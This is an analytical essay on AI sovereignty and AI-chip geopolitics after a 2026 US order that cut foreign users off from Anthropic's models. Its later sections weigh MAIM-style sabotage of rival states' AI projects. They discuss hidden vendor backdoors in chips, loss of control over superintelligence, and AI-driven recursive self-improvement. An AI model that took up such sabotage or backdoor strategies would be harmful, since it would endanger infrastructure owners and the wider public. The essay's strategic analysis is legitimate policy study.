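The Commission's package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The Indian fund described in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) was an idea under debate two days after the order. Mistral, the French company that benefited most from the publicity, was making its sales pitch before the order. The Next Web recalled that Mistral's chief executive had warned in 2025 against letting American firms hold the keys to their customers' models.

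Large companies had already been hedging more cheaply. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while the models were unavailable, reported that Siemens, Renault and Orange used American, European and Chinese models side by side. Researchers told the magazine that most European businesses still cared more about performance and cost than about sovereignty. That June, the software company SAP wrote that fully local infrastructure might be "neither feasible nor desirable".

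CEPA, a Washington think tank, claimed, without giving figures, that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted only that countries might turn to Chinese AI. Both may be right. Few departures would have been visible in the first months, because a company can switch models without telling anyone and a ministry may have to wait years for a contract to expire.

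The order was also only a mild test of customers' loyalty, because they had used the two models for just three days and few could have come to depend on them. They could still use Anthropic's earlier models or competing ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A customer that had built its business around American models for years and then lost them all would have much more reason to leave American vendors, though leaving would also be much harder.

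### How far smaller states can replace American models

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) concludes that states without leading AI companies cannot realistically train models that keep up with the best. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should exceed $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, one of the better national efforts, draws about five megawatts.

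Money alone would not buy independence either. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. It no longer depends on the United States for daily computing, but it still does when it needs to buy more chips.

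Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can afford the more modest option of running capable models on computers they control, which they estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The models would mostly be open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. If the owner of a copy stores the weights and hosts the model itself, the copy keeps working whatever the developer or any government later decides.

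The best open-weight models still trail the leading American models at some tasks. In July 2026 British and American government testers had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times. A weaker model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. But the most useful fallback is Chinese, and in July the American government was reportedly considering limits on the use of such models. It might therefore restrict both an ally's first choice and its substitute.

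Woodward and Rogoyski also advise governments to use at least two suppliers, rehearse switching between them, and seek contracts that guarantee notice before a withdrawal. Such a contract would have helped little in June, because Anthropic could not have promised to keep serving customers in defiance of an export order. Only the American government could have given a reliable guarantee.

### Generators and utilities

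The difference between stopping a service and disabling a sold product is like the difference between an electricity company and a generator maker. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, written before the June order, uses this comparison to argue against Lutnick's hope that Chinese developers would become addicted to American chips. An electricity company can cut off a customer at any time, but once a generator is running, its maker can't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later buy a different brand. The essay recommends that Washington rent out computing power or export models instead of selling chips if it wants lasting influence.

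The June order supports the first half of the comparison. Anthropic did not need a backdoor to stop its models, because they ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If the same customers had bought Nvidia chips and installed an open-weight model, the order would not have affected their data centres. Only a working vendor channel could have stopped those machines from abroad.

Generators do need spare parts, however, and AI chips need support. Nvidia supplies the firmware, drivers and CUDA programming software. If it stopped supporting its chips, the installed versions would go on working, but the owner would miss security fixes, might struggle to run new kinds of models, and would get no replacements for broken chips. The loss of chips would be real but slow. If 5 percent failed each year, to take an invented figure, about 86 percent would still be running after three years.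 The comparison fails completely only for a chip that needs regular permission from its maker to run, which would be like a generator that burns a fuel only its maker sells.

The difficulty of leaving CUDA is the best argument that chips create dependence anyway. The essay's counterargument is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved most of their work off Nvidia's chips without any political pressure. But both had exceptional engineers and access to good alternatives, which most foreign buyers lack.

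The essay's recommendation of services has a weakness: a service that is easy to stop may also be easy to replace. A customer can switch from one hosted model to another in days or weeks, whereas a country may need years to replace its chip supplier. One company's model is therefore a poor chokepoint as long as its competitors keep selling. Washington would have real power over an ally only if it could cut off all the leading American services at once. It took a small step in that direction on 26 June, when OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners.

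### Pricing the reaction of bystanders

Allies can look for a substitute even if nobody has cut them off. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI, since no American promise of continued access could be entirely credible. Galileo also served European industry and prestige, and it did not offer its first services until 2016. The parallel suggests that the reaction to the June order could seriously harm the United States and still take many years to appear.

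A government that values a cut-off only by the harm to its target will use it too often. In the invented example from the discussion of rare earths, using a chokepoint lowers its chance of surviving the year from 95 to 90 percent. The holder did best to act at stakes of 4 or more, and the chokepoint was worth about 57. Now suppose that each use also costs the holder 6 in lost trade with bystanders. The holder then does best to act only at stakes of 8 or more, and the chokepoint's value falls to 6.33 / 0.1675, or about 38. The same cost takes a third off the chokepoint's value, compared with less than a fifth for the single-use backdoor, because the holder pays it every time it uses the chokepoint.

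The government can undo an open cut-off of a service, which is a large advantage over sabotage. Lutnick could restore Mythos 5 to some users while he negotiated over the rest, and when he accepted Anthropic's new safeguards, customers had their models back the next day. If American officials had used a backdoor to wreck chips in foreign data centres and then decided they had overestimated the danger, they could have offered only compensation. The owners would also have had to wonder whether every other American chip they had contained a backdoor. A shutdown that left the chips intact would be easier to reverse, but it would still reveal the backdoor.

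For these reasons, a reversible cut-off would probably do less harm to the government that orders it than sabotage causing the same disruption. But officials may order a cut-off on weaker evidence if they expect to be able to reverse it. The June order applied to every foreign user because of a reported flaw that a new filter largely fixed within 18 days. Customers might forgive one such interruption, but a second would give them reason to plan for more.

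## Can a hidden channel deter a rival's AI project?

Lutnick's order could stop foreigners from using an American service, but it could not have stopped another government from training an equally powerful model on its own machines. To deter such projects, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in 2025 that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

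A backdoor in imported chips seems well suited to deterring a rival's AI project because it could stop a data centre without a missile strike or any deaths. But it is hard to make the threat believable without revealing the backdoor, and the best evidence on this problem comes from the Cold War.

### Why states would sabotage each other's AI

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument in reply to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to overpower every other state, including nuclear powers. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would act before the project was finished. On this view, the activity that most needs deterring is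 an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors, potentially turning a small lead into a huge one.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The least severe are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by deniable physical sabotage such as cutting fibre-optic cables, and then by the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. A state would probably start with the least severe attacks, which are already common between rivals, and each attack would serve as a warning to the target that worse could follow.

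A vendor backdoor would be one way to carry out the cyberattack, but it provides only one step on the escalation ladder. If the attack uses up the backdoor and the rival continues its project, the saboteur must either turn to more violent means or give up.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack. A MAIM attack is meant to stop the project itself, so a backdoor could be useful even if it had deterred nobody. But to stop a project, a government wants to surprise its rival, whereas to deter one, it needs the rival to worry beforehand.

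The more stable versions of MAIM depend on both sides leaving themselves exposed, for example by building data centres far from cities and not protecting them too heavily. A government might agree to that if its rival did the same, but it can't agree to leave open a backdoor it doesn't know about. If it found one, it would have little reason to leave it open unless it had a similar hold over the other side.

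### The critics and the replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, were among MAIM's main critics. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that either country could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A backdoor in a widely used chip would partly answer the first objection, because it might reach many sites at once, but it would not help officials decide when to act.

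Another RAND objection is that a government forced to choose between stopping its own project and losing it to sabotage loses about as much either way, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still slow the rival by forcing it to spend money and time on protection, and that a series of escalating attacks would show how seriously other states took the matter. This reply is reasonable for a state with many ways to attack but weak for one with a single-use backdoor, because a rival that expects a three-month delay has no reason to abandon the whole project to avoid it.

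Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves by small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Attacks might also fail, and the victim could rebuild. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid.

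That example does little to show that a backdoor could deter a rival. Other governments know that the United States has nuclear weapons, though they may be unsure when it would use them. With a backdoor, they would also be unsure whether it existed.

Jason Ross Arnold raised a different difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. If they attacked because of that mistake, they would waste a hidden channel that works only once. They might also miss a real advance, as many of them did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

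A backdoor that can also spy might reduce such mistakes by showing what the rival's machines were doing. But shutting the machines down would probably end the spying too, as blowing up Hezbollah's radios ended Israel's eavesdropping. The attacker could not then see whether the rival had stopped the work or moved it elsewhere.

Delaney gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of delaying AI development by at least six months. For the case in which the United States leads, he multiplies the chances that China would expect to lose nearly all its power (70 percent), that it would then attack effectively (60 percent), and that the United States would back down (60 percent). These figures are his own judgements, and he treats them as largely independent. The six-month standard is more useful than the estimate, because a backdoor that only switched machines off would have trouble delaying development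 that long.

### Threatening with a secret

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the credibility problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if America attacks, but has not yet told anyone, so the machine deters nobody. The Soviets could have solved this by announcing the machine, since it would still have worked. Many real secret weapons, however, would stop working if they were revealed. The United States has allegedly looked for electronic ways to disable North Korean missiles before launch, and if North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploited, it could repair them.

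The owner of a hidden channel can keep quiet and deter nobody, or claim to have it and risk disbelief. If the owner proves the claim, the rival can start on a countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula that deterrence equals capability multiplied by will multiplied by belief. Because the terms are multiplied, even a perfect weapon held by a determined government deters nobody if the other side does not believe in it.

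Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can benefit from revealing a secret weapon, because looking strong can be worth some loss of military advantage. Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such weapons, but Green and Long say they overlooked these rivalries. They argue that revealing a capability is more attractive if the state could replace it and if the rival would struggle to counter it. A capability that is unique and easy to counter should stay secret.

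Their longest case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them. Both tests favoured keeping this secret, and the Navy did, fearing that the Soviet Union would otherwise build quieter submarines. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union did build them, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

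According to East German intelligence, an American programme in the 1980s called CANOPY WING aimed to disrupt the Soviet command system, including its control over nuclear forces. Washington gave no hint of the programme, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration did reveal that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence messages. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were slow to reform and would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

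The third case is stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked but fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them.

These cases support the advice to conceal more strongly than the advice to reveal. The submarine case is direct evidence of the harm disclosure can do. Releasing the airliner intercepts won an argument about who was lying, which is different from deterring an attack, and Green and Long say only that the stealth disclosures may have strengthened deterrence. The known details of CANOPY WING come from a foreign spy service.

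Holmes accepts most of their argument but thinks they make the choice too stark, because a state can often reveal what a weapon does and hide how it does it. He also warns that a completely secret weapon may fail when needed because nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions. This is a serious problem for a backdoor, because its holder could rehearse on similar machines at home but could run a full trial on the rival's own network only once.

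Another criticism is that secret technology may spread (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*). Revealing a backdoor could be especially harmful in this way, because American data centres use the same kinds of chips as foreign ones. Criminals and other governments would know to look for it, and the country that revealed it might have more machines at risk than its rival.

### Silence, hints and disclosure

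Under both tests, the holder of a single backdoor should keep it secret. The backdoor would be hard to replace, because arranging another route into machines the rival already owns could take years, and an inspection might uncover both routes. The rival could also respond to a disclosure within days by disconnecting its machines from outside networks.

A rival may suspect a backdoor even if the government says nothing about one. China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of possible backdoors although Washington had never said there were any. But a silent government can't control how strong the rival's suspicion is or connect it to a demand such as "stop this training run".

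A government might hint at a backdoor to deter a rival without giving away the details. But a government with no backdoor can give the same hint, and it has less to lose because an inspection would find nothing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its chips contain a backdoor. It expects a government that has one to hint at it only one time in five, for fear of provoking a search, and a government without one to hint three times in five. If the rival hears a hint, it should lower its estimate to about 8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6)). A real government would not calculate this precisely, but it would have good reason to ask why anyone with a working backdoor would mention it.

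Deception would also work less well for a hidden channel than it did for stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had to understand stealth before it could build a radar to defeat it, but a data centre's owner can block any channel that depends on an outside signal without knowing which component contains the channel.

Publicly proving that the channel exists would overcome the rival's disbelief, but the government would lose the channel. This makes most sense for a government that has several unrelated channels and can sacrifice one to make the rival take the others seriously. Even then, the rival would inspect and isolate all its machines, as Hezbollah stopped trusting all its devices after the pagers exploded. A declared lock avoids the problem of proof, but the rival has to agree to buy chips that have one.

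Disclosure may also be reasonable at the last moment. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, find that revealing a secret capability in a crisis can be worthwhile when it replaces direct military action or makes brinkmanship less risky. A government about to bomb a data centre might first prove that it could have switched the machines off. It would lose the backdoor, but avoiding an air strike would justify that loss if the rival agreed to talk. By then, though, the rival would be afraid of the bombing rather than the backdoor.

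### A race with a finish line

The case for using a backdoor is strongest if a single event would settle the rivalry for good. For example, two states might be building an AI system that would give the first to finish permanent dominance. The rival needs 6 more months and the saboteur needs 8. A backdoor that can delay the rival once, by 3 months, would let the saboteur finish first.

If the saboteur uses the backdoor, the rival finishes in month 9, a month after the saboteur. The rival will then want to replace every imported chip, but that takes years and the race is already over. In the timing model, a holder saves a backdoor because a better occasion may come. Here there will be no later occasion, so the saboteur has no reason to save it past the last date when using it would still change the result.

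If the saboteur needs 14 months to finish, the same attack moves the rival's finish from month 6 to month 9, but the rival still wins by 5 months. The saboteur has lost its channel, and probably its chip sales and any intelligence it was collecting, without changing who comes first. An attack reverses the order only if the delay is longer than the rival's lead.

The successful case has a margin of just one month, which small changes can remove:

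| What happens | Rival finishes | Saboteur finishes | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Month 6 | Month 8 | Rival |
| The attack delays the rival by 3 months | Month 9 | Month 8 | Saboteur |
| The rival retaliates and delays the saboteur by 2 months | Month 9 | Month 10 | Rival |
| 40 percent of the rival's computing power is out of reach | Month 7.8 | Month 8 | Rival |
| The rival isolates its machines in advance, which costs it a month | Month 7 | Month 8 | Rival |
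| The saboteur needs 14 months | Month 9 | Month 14 | Rival |

The saboteur would also have to know when the rival will finish. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to need 3, 6 or 9 months, and an attack would add 3 months. The attack changes the winner only if the rival needs 6. A rival that needs 3 months will still finish first, in month 6, and one that needs 9 would have lost anyway.

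The row in which the rival isolates its machines matters most for deterrence. A rival that suspected a backdoor would accept any precaution that delayed it by less than its two-month lead, rather than abandon a project it expected to win. In this example, the saboteur could gain at most a delay of less than two months from a believable threat, and it would lose the channel it might have used to win the race.

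### Is there a finish line?

Mazarr doubts that such a moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant scientific result would need testing, and new weapons would need factories, so a lead in AI might take years to become a lead in power. Wildeford and Delaney add that the side that is behind might steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate.

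Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They expect that process to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to interfere. But a slower process would also give the trailing side more time to catch up or steal the leader's work, and give the target more time to restore its machines. A single three-month interruption matters most if the decisive period is short, but a saboteur is also least likely to recognize a short period in time to act.

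The two versions of the example differ much less if the race has no finish line. If each month of lead is worth the same amount, an attack that turns a two-month deficit into a one-month lead is worth exactly as much as one that cuts an eight-month deficit to five months. Neither attack permanently decides the race, so the loss of the channel and the customers matters again.

Governments may still act as if the AI race had a finish line, even though it doesn't. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build human-level AI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making AI systems and defences resilient enough to survive a rival's progress, whoever leads. Mazarr likewise recommends that states disperse and protect their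 AI facilities and publicly promise not to attack each other's. If states followed this advice, their own backdoors would lose much of their value, but so would those held against them.

### Domestic chips and isolated networks

A rival can weaken the threat without replacing all its foreign chips. If the backdoor in the example stops only 60 percent of the rival's computing power for 3 months, the rest can do 1.2 months' worth of normal work in that time. The delay is then 1.8 months, which is less than the rival's 2-month lead. To stay ahead, the rival needs just over a third of its computing power on machines that the backdoor cannot reach.

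In practice it would need more, because engineers cannot instantly move a training run from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which need different software. China's position is also hard to judge because, although Nvidia supplied only about a third of the AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, the projects an American government would most want to stop could depend on Nvidia far more than the average buyer.

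Isolating the machines is cheaper than replacing them and protects against every channel that needs outside contact, but it slows maintenance and prevents customers from using the machines over the internet. A laboratory training one important model could accept these drawbacks more easily than a cloud company. The threat is therefore likely to be weakest against a secret military project, which would probably work offline anyway, and stronger against the commercial services that MAIM's supporters would prefer to leave alone.

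The example also fits the real market badly. Discussions of MAIM usually assume that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, but American companies sell AI chips to China, and China sells very few to American data centres. A backdoor in the American chips would belong to the country that was already ahead, which would have no rival's lead to overturn. It could use the backdoor to lengthen its own lead, or because it feared that the rival would lose control of a dangerous system. In the second case, a short delay would not remove the danger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the assumption behind such interventions, that a successful one forestalls the creation of smarter-than-human systems.

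### Retaliation and escalation

Fear of retaliation could stop a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project, so its threat to do so might not deter the rival. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. An American government considering whether to disable Chinese data centres would have to take China's nuclear weapons into account in the same way.

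Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power. The RAND critics called threats of this kind "unilateral and coercive". Other governments would accept one description or the other depending on whether they believed the project was that dangerous. The saboteur's best evidence of the danger might come from the channel it had just used, and it would have trouble publishing that evidence without confirming how it had been spying.

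The source of a backdoor attack would be less ambiguous than that of most cyberattacks. If thousands of machines from one country's suppliers fail during a crisis, their owner will blame that country, whether or not investigators can prove it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat to stop a project doesn't depend on the victim knowing who carried it out. But the holder of a vendor backdoor could not count on anonymity to protect it from retaliation.

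The attack might also disrupt more than its target. Delaney notes that AI facilities are closely connected to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on them as more hostile than intended. If the same machines help run hospitals or process military intelligence, the owner cannot immediately tell whether the attacker wanted to delay a model or was preparing for war.

A more destructive attack would solve the problem of short delays but make this problem worse. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If a saboteur permanently ruined the rival's chips and the saboteur's government refused to sell replacements, the delay could exceed 8 months, and even the saboteur that needed 14 months would finish first. The rival's leaders would then be most willing to take extreme risks, because they would know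 they were about to lose the race for good.

An open refusal to sell chips is, on its own, a better threat than a hidden backdoor because it doesn't need secrecy. It would do little to stop a project that needed only 6 more months, but it might matter more than any backdoor against one still being planned.

### What doubt can do

The target of a backdoor threat may not be able to confirm that its machines are safe. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance of a backdoor and runs an inspection that would detect a real one half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, its estimate should fall only to about 11 percent. Repeating the same inspection may not help, because it would probably miss the same things. A government that believes its survival is at stake might not ignore an 11 percent risk.

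The doubt can extend to the models trained on the hardware. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with sensitive military work. This is the best argument for a vague threat, because a cautious military may act on a possibility it thinks unlikely. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes a related benefit of partial disclosure, which can provoke competitors into spending on countermeasures to something they only partly understand.

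If checks kept a tenth of a cluster's machines out of use, 6 months of work would take about 6.7 months. This delay would not change the result in the example, although years of such checks across a whole industry could be very expensive. The supplier would also be hurt if its other customers wanted the same checks.

Doubt about its hardware could prevent a rival's project only if the rival had no acceptable machines and could not get any in time. China was not in that position in 2026. Its companies could still use the Nvidia chips they already had, domestic chips, and machines they rented abroad. No government is publicly known to have given up an advanced AI project because it feared a backdoor.

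Switching to domestic chips can still slow a project for a while if those chips are worse or scarce. But every domestic chip that replaces a foreign one reduces the share of the project's hardware that the backdoor can reach, so the threat weakens as the rival responds to it. The Soviet Union reacted similarly to American submarine-hunting. It built quieter submarines and, as its missiles gained range, kept the submarines in protected waters near its own coast, where their missiles could still reach the United States.
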